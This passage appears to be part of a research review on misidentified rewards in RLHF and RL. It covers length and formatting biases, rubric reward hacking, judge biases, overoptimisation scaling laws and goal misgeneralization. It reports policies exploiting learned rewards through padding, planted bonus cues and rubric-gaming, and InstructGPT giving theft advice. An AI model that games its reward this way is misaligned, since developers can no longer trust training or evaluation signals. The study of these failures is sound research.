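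The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon in their rewritten pairs, people liked it less than the training data implied. In the training data, jargon probably accompanied something annotators valued, such as expertise.

The reward models' preference for structured answers, by contrast, reflects the preferences of the people who labelled the data, though the resulting lists may annoy some readers. Annotators chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one answer had structure, and people preferred structure even more strongly in the rewritten pairs. The reward models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of those rewritten pairs.

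### Bold type and lists

Formatting is easier to isolate, because a script can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took several formatting patterns and, for each one, built 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that pattern. A neutral judge would choose the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5% of pairs for bold type, 87% for emojis and 76% for lists. The reward models varied more. One chose bold type in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%, and another chose bold type in 98% but was neutral about lists.

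Zhang and colleagues then measured how much data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example with bold type or lists from a preference dataset and fitted a reward model to the rest. They then added small numbers of pairs in which only the preferred answer had this formatting, and refitted the model.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
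|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 examples. The design made it easy for so few examples to have an effect. All other bold text had been removed, so the added pairs were the only evidence about bold type, and they all agreed. In a normal dataset, some answers with bold type lose, which would weaken the effect. Other rare patterns may also have few contradictory examples. Emojis, unlike length, are absent from most answers, so a few hundred pairs could determine how a reward model treats them.

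The model fitted without any added pairs still chose bold type 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a significant bias that remained after the filtering. But with 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the evidence for a bias is weak.

### Rubrics

Rubric rewards, in which a judge checks a list of explicit criteria instead of giving an overall impression, appear to have similar problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, then had three leading models from different companies compare the trained policy with the original. In the medical run with the more accurate of two training judges, the three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original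 on 78.4% when they did not.

The trained policy's ratings on a seven-point scale may explain this. Its answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 rubric items and found that 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

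A rubric of this kind encourages length without mentioning it, because each extra sentence has some chance of meeting another criterion and little chance of lowering the score. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and they trained only one policy per setting. The judges without a rubric may also have marked down long answers simply for being long, which would exaggerate the decline. But the number of incorrect claims in the answers also rose, which a penalty for length would not explain.

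The judge can also misapply the rubric. When GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, was used, the three reference models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% at the end. In many of these cases, the judge had accepted an answer that was on topic but never made the required claim, or had given full credit to an answer that met only half of a criterion. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about one-seventh as many. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that training reward and independently measured quality diverged, and traced the gap to template-like shortcuts in the answers.

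Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted surface cues in a rubric reward to see which ones a policy would learn to exploit. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 to answers with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The researchers also used an odds ratio, where 1 means no association, to measure whether the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 training steps.

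On instruction-following tasks, self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, and exploitation began around step 478. Particular words had a ratio of 1.09, and exploitation began around step 116. In the three runs on health questions, higher ratios also went with earlier exploitation. Six runs are few, but the result makes sense because a cue that accompanies good answers becomes more frequent as the policy improves, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. Correlation with quality also helps a surface feature get into a learned reward.

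### Language-model judges

Tests of language models as judges give conflicting results on length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of existing answers. The correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every model. They caution that they used a single set of instructions, and they switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Existing answers also differ in content, so if a judge favored complete answers and penalized padding, the two effects could cancel and leave a correlation near zero.

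*Judging the Judges* (2026) used edited pairs of answers to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In some pairs the longer answer contained filler, and in others the shorter answer had been cut off, so the longer one was more complete. Three of the five judges, including a Llama model, favoured padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude mildly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. On the truncated pairs, all five chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

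By October 2026, the bias toward padding had reversed in newer judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024. They counted how many verdicts an irrelevant change reversed, beyond those that changed when they repeated the same question. Swapping the order of the answers reversed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the newer judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. All five newer judges were biased against padding when it was in the better answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased toward it.

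The same study included eight typed decision models. Like reward models, they return numbers instead of text, giving a probability for each permitted verdict. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Tone also swayed the newer language-model judges. However, the two answers in each pair were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite can reduce, so Lukassen and colleagues can't say how much of the drop is due to tone alone.

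The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer contained an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better answer did, because the model avoided the citation in both cases. A benchmark that places cues only in worse answers, as many tests of padding and citations do, would have recorded this avoidance as an improvement.

Verdicts also show only part of the effect. For several cues, there were about a fifth of prompts on which the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. An evaluation that counts wins would miss these shifts, but if a developer used the probability as a reward, they would be passed to the policy in full.

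### When length is spurious

The main objection to calling length spurious is that it is often informative. Explaining three causes of a disease takes more words than explaining one. Singhal and colleagues concede that longer answers may be more informative, and one of their results supports this. When they trained a model with a reward based only on length, simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of the starting model.

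Rewarding length is unsafe, even though the objection is right that length correlates with quality. Suppose the true reward is the number of relevant facts, and each fact takes 20 words. A reward of 0.05 per word then correctly gives 3 to an answer with three facts in 60 words and 6 to one with six facts in 120 words. But if a policy pads the three-fact answer to 200 words, it earns 10, more than the six-fact answer, although the padding adds none of the facts that determine quality.

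Padding answers with filler and truncating them can together show whether a judge responds to content or only to length. A judge biased toward length will choose the longer answer in both tests, and one biased against length will choose the shorter in both. A judge that responds to content will choose the longer answer only when the shorter one is missing something. The truncation results in *Judging the Judges* show that judges that do not reward filler can still strongly prefer complete answers.

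When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data by length, the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and simulated annotators preferred them to the standard policy's answers in 57% of comparisons. Much of the extra length on Stack was therefore unnecessary, at least for these annotators. On RLCD, the policy trained on balanced data won only 44% of comparisons. That result is harder to interpret because balancing had barely changed the RLCD reward model's correlation with length and had made the model less accurate.

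A feature can be spurious for one prompt and causal for another. Extra steps help a student who asked for an explanation but annoy someone who asked for a number. Hedging improves a wrong answer and slightly weakens a right one, so a reward model that scores hedging the same way in every answer will misjudge some of them. Penalizing citations is sensible when the sources are invented, as they were in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, but would be a mistake when the sources are real.

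For this reason, Fein and colleagues allowed reward models to have a preference about length, as long as verbosity did not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. This modest standard is easy to check in maths, but it gives little guidance for essays or advice, which have no answer key.

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on whose judgement counts as the true reward. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred answers with emojis and links, while human raters did not. A reward model fitted to GPT-4's labels could reproduce that preference and show no error on test data labelled by GPT-4. The emojis and links would still be spurious features if the developer wanted to satisfy the system's users rather than GPT-4.

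Human approval isn't always the right standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models chose flattering answers about as often as human raters did, so measured against those raters, the models showed little bias to correct. Fein and colleagues used factual correctness as the standard instead, and found that every reward model they tested sometimes stopped favoring a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one.

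## What happens when a policy is trained on a misidentified reward

A benchmark of fixed answers can show that a reward model favours some feature, but not how much of that feature a policy will produce when trained on the reward. Training moves the policy towards behaviour that the learned reward scores highly, where the correlation from the training data may no longer hold.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

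Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R / β), where R is the learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.5, an answer whose reward is 1 higher than another's has its odds over that answer multiplied by 7.4, and a difference of 3 multiplies them by about 400. A rare answer can therefore become common if its learned reward is high enough, though an answer that the starting policy never gives keeps a probability of zero.

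In the worked example of quality q and length l, the fitted reward was 0.1q + 0.9l. It matched the true reward, q, on every training pair because quality and length always rose together. Suppose that in the starting policy's answers both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is ρ. For a linear reward, Lamparth and colleagues show that the best policy keeps the same variances and correlation and only moves the means. Each mean moves by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β:

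change in quality = (0.1 + 0.9ρ) / β

change in length = (0.9 + 0.1ρ) / β

The table gives the results for β = 0.5, with the true reward for comparison.

| Correlation in the starting policy | Quality, learned reward | Length, learned reward | Quality, true reward | Length, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
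| −0.3 | −0.34 | 1.74 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

If length and quality are perfectly correlated in the policy's answers, as they are in the training pairs, the misidentified reward does no harm. As the correlation falls, the gain in quality shrinks while the gain in length hardly changes. Below a correlation of −1/9, training makes the answers worse.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whatever the direction. In the uncorrelated case, the policy trained on the learned reward ends up 1.64 nats from its starting point (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and the one trained on the true reward ends up 2 nats away. If training on the true reward had moved the policy only 1.64 nats, quality would have risen by 1.81 instead of 0.2. Doubling β halves every change in the table, so a stronger penalty shrinks a loss of quality but never turns it into a gain.

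A small weight can also have a large effect if the feature varies widely. Suppose a reward gives quality, which has a standard deviation of 1, its full weight of 1, and gives a weight of 0.1 to an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 10. At β = 0.5, the mean of the unrelated feature moves by 0.1 × 100 / 0.5 = 20, or two standard deviations. Quality also moves by two of its standard deviations. The reaching robot learned to spin for a similar reason.

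### When low test error guarantees a good policy

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask how accurate a learned reward must be before it is safe to optimise. They measure a policy's failure by its regret, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable, divided by the gap between the best and the worst, so regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. The error of a learned reward R̂ is its average absolute difference from the true reward R over the data distribution D, divided by the range of R.

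The first half of their result is reassuring. If D gives every combination of state s and action a some probability, then for any regret limit L there is an error ε small enough to guarantee that the best policy under R̂ has regret below L. It is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D(s, a) × L,

where J is a policy's total discounted true reward, γ is the discount and min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest combination. The factors before min D(s, a) multiply to at most 1/√2. If the rarest combination makes up one in a million examples and L is 0.1, the formula requires an error below about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues show that no bound of this kind could be looser by more than a factor of √2.

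The second half fixes the permitted error, ε, first. If a policy has regret of at least L and its behaviour makes up less than a share ε of the training data, then some learned reward has an error of at most ε and makes that bad policy optimal. One such reward matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's behaviour, which it gives the maximum score. Its error is zero on most of the data and at most the full range on the rest, so the average stays below ε. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose behaviour doesn't overlap, no dataset can cover them all, so every data distribution is unsafe. With a permitted error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough.

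In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of those styles will be almost absent from the data. A reward model could give harmful answers in one of these rare styles a high score with hardly any increase in its test error.

The data in the worked example don't meet even the condition for the first half, because quality and length have the same value in every answer. The fitted reward therefore has zero error on the data, yet training a policy on it can still lower quality.

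### What a KL penalty adds

With a KL penalty, Fluri and colleagues obtain a weaker guarantee. If the data cover everything and the error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty. But the negative result still holds with the penalty. Data sampled from the starting policy are unsafe for RLHF if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer that the starting policy gives rarely enough.

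This follows from the formula for the best policy. Suppose a bad answer has a starting probability of one in a million and all other answers have a learned reward of 0. At β = 0.5, the bad answer gets half of the new policy's probability if its learned reward is 0.5 × log(1,000,000) = 6.9. This mistake adds only about 0.000007 to the average error, because the answer is rare in the data. For rarer answers, the required reward grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so the contribution to the average error keeps falling.

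These worst-case results prove that a bad reward with low error exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case. Spurious features are one reason to expect trouble in practice, because a network can learn such a reward by relying on the feature that is easier to extract.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the size of the largest errors in the learned reward affects the KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no improvement in true reward. Suppose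 the starting policy gives an answer with an error of 10,000 once in a million times. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times gains 10 in average learned reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Outputting the best one 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 nats and average reward by less than 0.03, so this particular failure seems unlikely for those models.

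The reassuring half of the result assumes that the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, and a spurious feature can violate that assumption. In the worked example, the error is (0.1q + 0.9l) − q = 0.9(l − q), which is normally distributed and so has light tails, but it falls as quality rises. When the correlation between quality and length is below −1/9, weakening the penalty lowers quality without limit.

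### Gains that turn into losses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimised against a learned reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these comparisons, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The gold score rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

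With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

d(a − b × d) for best-of-N selection, and

d(a − b × log d) for RL,

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose its form using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

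The true reward rises and then falls only if the trade-off between it and the spurious feature changes along the way. Random error in the learned reward is not enough to cause the fall. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, then on average half of any increase in the learned reward is an increase in the true reward, and the true reward never declines. The linear example of quality and length has no peak either, because weaker penalties only enlarge the same change.

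In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why optimising a learned reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible sets of frequencies form a shape with flat faces, and the total reward is a linear function on that shape. Optimisation first moves the policy straight in the direction of the learned reward, which also raises the true reward if the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it can only slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

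The same thing happens in a simplified version with quality (q) and length (l). Suppose the policy starts at zero on both, neither can fall below zero, and their sum can't exceed 2, perhaps because a longer answer leaves less room for careful work. Under the reward 0.1q + 0.9l, the policy moves in a straight line until quality is 0.2 and length is 1.8. The sum is then at its limit, so the policy can increase its reward only by trading quality for length. It ends with a quality of 0 and a length of 2.

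Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small environments, such as grid worlds, where they could compute the policies without the unreliability of deep RL. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They generated the rewards at random and mixed them in varying proportions, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often real reward models fail.

More data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that is proportional to

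√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about a quarter.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With error-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score between datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A formula using log M without the square root did almost as well for the smallest model, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. The theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw and includes no features, spurious or causal. The limit it describes therefore applies even when no correlation misleads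 the reward model. The experiments reweighted or selected among existing answers and didn't train a policy.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for RL also fits these algorithms' results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Smaller models and models allowed less KL divergence relied more on length. Adding a length correction changed the results but didn't stop the decline.

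A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before giving a verdict consistently outperform verdict-only models on validation tasks, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers use the reward models to train a policy.

### Stopping early

If the true reward rises before it falls, a designer can try to stop at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that needs no access to the true reward, only an upper limit θ on the angle between the true and learned rewards. Training stops when

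gain in learned reward / distance moved < sin θ × |R|,

where |R| is the gain per unit of distance in the learned reward's own direction. In the simplified example, |R| is 0.906 and the angle is 84 degrees, so the threshold is 0.900. The first stretch gains 0.906 per unit and training continues. Sliding along the limit gains only 0.566, so training stops with quality at 0.2. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 30 degrees would have a threshold of 0.453, and training would continue until quality was back at 0.

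In experiments, the rule prevented the decline in every case. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could start to fall. Early stopping also can't recover what a correct reward would have gained. In the simplified example, the policy could have reached a quality of 2, but stopping at the best moment gives it only 0.2.

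When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A simpler approach is to monitor a separate evaluation score during training. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that ends a training job after a set number of consecutive declines in this score and keeps the checkpoint from before the first decline. This works only if the evaluation doesn't share the reward model's fault. If both favour long answers, the evaluation score will keep rising along with the reward.

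### Using the same reward to train a second policy

Many preference-learning systems train the reward and the policy together. Raters compare examples of the policy's latest behaviour, and the developers use those comparisons to update the reward. A good final policy may then be little evidence that the final reward is accurate, because the reward only had to be accurate for what the policy was doing at the time.

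One test of a learned reward is to freeze it once its training ends and train a new policy on it from scratch. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used this test in a short part of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a study of nine Atari games, and reported some cases of reward hacking. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues examined it systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They call it a relearning failure when the new policy scores poorly on the true reward.

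Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training made the original policies better and the new policies worse, so judging the rewards by the original policies would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

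McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data is the cause. A well-trained policy mostly produces good behaviour, so the comparisons contain little about bad behaviour or the steps that lead from bad to good. A new policy starts with random behaviour, for which the reward function has had almost no training data. They didn't find the same effect of training time in small environments with a limited number of states, so the effect may not be general.

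One of those environments, which has two rooms joined by a doorway, shows how relearning can fail. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outer room, and the reward networks wrongly gave high scores to some outer states. Some new policies trained on these networks earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged the rewards of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the networks' errors in the outer room partly cancelled. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so only the relearning test revealed the difference.

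Averaging can remove errors that vary between the five networks, but it would not remove a preference for length that all five had learned from the same data.

### Retraining the reward as the policy changes

If the problem is that the policy starts producing outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, new comparisons of its current outputs should help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small language models and a gold reward model as the rater. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they fitted a new reward model and trained the policy again.

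The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed with each round. After one round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 nats had negative gold scores, while after four rounds gold scores stayed positive even at high divergence. Fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every design the researchers tried.

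Results also depended on the starting point of each round, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Once a policy stops producing alternative answers, a better reward can't easily correct it.

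Tien and colleagues tried to fix their robot policies with new comparisons, but the attempt was only preliminary and did not succeed. In adversarial imitation, constantly retraining the discriminator is part of the problem, because its labels record only who produced the behaviour. Retraining can correct a reward's reliance on a spurious feature only when the new labels distinguish that feature from what the designers want.

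Another approach updates the reward as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. A fixed reward model would continue to score them highly. The proposed method adapts the scores by feeding the policy's internal states to the reward model. In a comparison of eight overoptimised and eight normal answers, these states differed clearly between the two groups. This suggests they could help detect overoptimisation, though the sample is too small to show how reliably.

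### Stalling and exploitation

Misidentified rewards lead to two kinds of failure, and which one occurs seems to depend on whether the policy can change the spurious feature. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which varied the policy's control over a feature while keeping everything else the same.

When a learned reward depends on a spurious feature, learning stalls if the policy can't change the feature, and the policy exploits it if it can. Żołna and colleagues found that learning stalled with discriminators that relied on the gripper's colour or had memorised the starting layouts. The reaching robot exploited its reward by spinning, and language models do so by writing more. Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe exploitation in imitation learning, where a policy trained on spurious features may settle in states that don't amount to meaningful behaviour.

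The formula for the best policy supports the distinction. If a feature z that the scene determines replaces length in the worked example, the reward is 0.1q + 0.9z. Everything the policy can do in a given scene has the same z, so 0.9z cancels and the policy optimises 0.1q alone. At β = 0.5, quality rises by 0.2 instead of 2, because most of the reward's weight is on something the policy can't affect.

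Stronger optimisation affects the two cases differently. With z fixed, reducing β to 0.05 restores the full gain of 2 in quality. With length under the policy's control and a correlation of −0.3, the same reduction increases the loss of quality from 0.34 to 3.4. In practice, the first case is harder to repair than the formula suggests, because differences in z between scenes add noise to the reward.

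A policy that can control a feature may not exploit it, because it also has to learn during training that doing so increases its reward. Some of the policies that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained never learned to collect the planted bonuses. Policies can also only partly control some features. For example, a robot can't change the lighting in a room, but it may be able to move to a brighter part of it.

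Stalling is easier to notice than exploitation. A stalled policy usually earns little learned reward, or its reward stops improving, so the designers can see that something is wrong. When a policy exploits errors in the learned reward, that reward keeps rising, and the training curve looks the same as it would if the policy were getting better at the task.

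## How misidentified rewards relate to goal misgeneralization

A policy can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

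On every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same behaviour and the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the coin. Running right was apparently easier to learn. The name for this failure, goal misgeneralization, comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022).

### What counts as pursuing a goal

Both groups exclude policies that simply break down in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory: an agent is seeking some reward, or a "device" is following a rule that isn't optimised for any reward. If the agent explanation fits better and the true reward is low, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that kept returning to the goal's old location was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised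 one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical in large environments.

Shah and colleagues also require that the policy be capable of the intended task in the new situation, and they don't limit the definition to RL. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression. When an expression contained no unknowns, Gopher still tended to ask a question first, such as "What's 6?"

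In another example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When paired instead with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own penalties.

A "goal" in this sense describes behaviour and implies nothing about what the network represents internally. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, compared the standard agent with a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves. The standard agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

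### Where the error sits

Misidentified rewards and goal misgeneralization both start from ambiguous training data. In the example of the large red boxes, size and redness each fitted every comparison, just as the coin and the right-hand end each fitted every training level of CoinRun. The same factors also determine which candidate is learned. Langosco and colleagues expect a policy to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. In their Keys and Chests game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. An agent trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to gather keys. When there were more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

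The two failures differ in whether the reward model or the policy resolves the ambiguity wrongly. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers intend, the objective they train on, and the objective that best describes the resulting behaviour. A misidentified reward is a gap between the intended objective and the training objective, often called outer misalignment. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the training objective and the policy's behaviour, often called inner misalignment.

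This difference matters most if training continues. Shah and colleagues trained an agent continuously in a world where it earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As the agent became competent, it cut down nearly everything and its reward collapsed. Because the reward was correct, the agent eventually learned from the collapse to leave enough trees standing. With a misidentified reward, further training can make the behaviour worse. A correct reward doesn't guarantee recovery either. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could not undo the damage.

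The boundary between misidentified rewards and goal misgeneralization is less clear for a policy that plans with an internal model of the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if this reward model is biased, a better model of the world can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Such a policy contains a misidentified reward even if the designers trained it on a correct one.

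### Four combinations

A reward can be right or wrong, and in new situations a policy can pursue either the goal it was trained on or a different one.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which the reward is correct and the agent learns the intended goal. They trained agents to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. Only apples earned reward. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had often experienced the environment after the monsters were gone, and in longer episodes it correctly stopped seeking shields.

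The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, as did a second agent from the apple game. This second agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and it kept collecting shields when there was nothing left to defend against.

The feeding robot that put the spoon behind the patient's head did what its learned reward favoured, but that reward was misidentified. Chen and colleagues cite CoinRun as an example of an agent confusing two goals, but in their own grid worlds the confusion arose in the reward model. A policy that stopped anywhere to calm the water in its glass would be correctly following a reward that contained this confusion.

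*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reward misidentification and goal misgeneralization can occur together. The closest experimental example is the CoinRun agent, which has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, so the critic plays a role similar to that of a learned reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall rather than the coin, while the actor had simply learned to run right.

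### A test that separates them

An agent that ignores the coin looks the same whatever its reward was, so behaviour alone cannot show which combination has occurred. Langosco and colleagues note in a footnote that unintended behaviour scores highly on the training reward if that reward was misspecified, but poorly if the policy learned a misgeneralized goal.

To apply this, a designer puts the policy in situations where the candidate goals require different behaviour, then uses the training reward to score both what the policy did and what it should have done. For example, the designer might place the coin halfway along the level and make the wall permeable.

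| Training reward | What the agent does | Reward for doing it | Reward for fetching the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the coin | Fetches the coin | High | High |
| Pays for the coin | Runs past it | Low | High |
| Pays for staying at the wall | Stays at the wall | High | Low |
| Pays for staying at the wall | Runs through the wall | Low | Low |

The intended behaviour also needs to be scored, because the score of the agent's behaviour alone would not distinguish the second row from the fourth. In Tien and colleagues' comparison of this kind, the bad policy scored higher than the good one under the feeding robot's learned reward, which places the robot in the third row.

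Shah and colleagues describe a case that this test could help to settle. InstructGPT, trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have contained few harmful requests, so "be informative" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such answers. Scoring the advice and a refusal with the original reward model would show which it favoured. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labels for such prompts were noisy, in which case the two scores might be too close to tell.

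A high score for the bad behaviour shows that the reward is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the reward caused the behaviour. If a reward model and a policy both learn from levels with the coin at the right-hand end, each could come to favour that end independently. To test whether the reward was the cause, the designer would have to correct it and retrain the agent. If the agent still ran past the coin, the policy would have misgeneralized despite a correct reward.

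### What reduces goal misgeneralization

The obvious remedy is more varied training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Other tasks needed more variation. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

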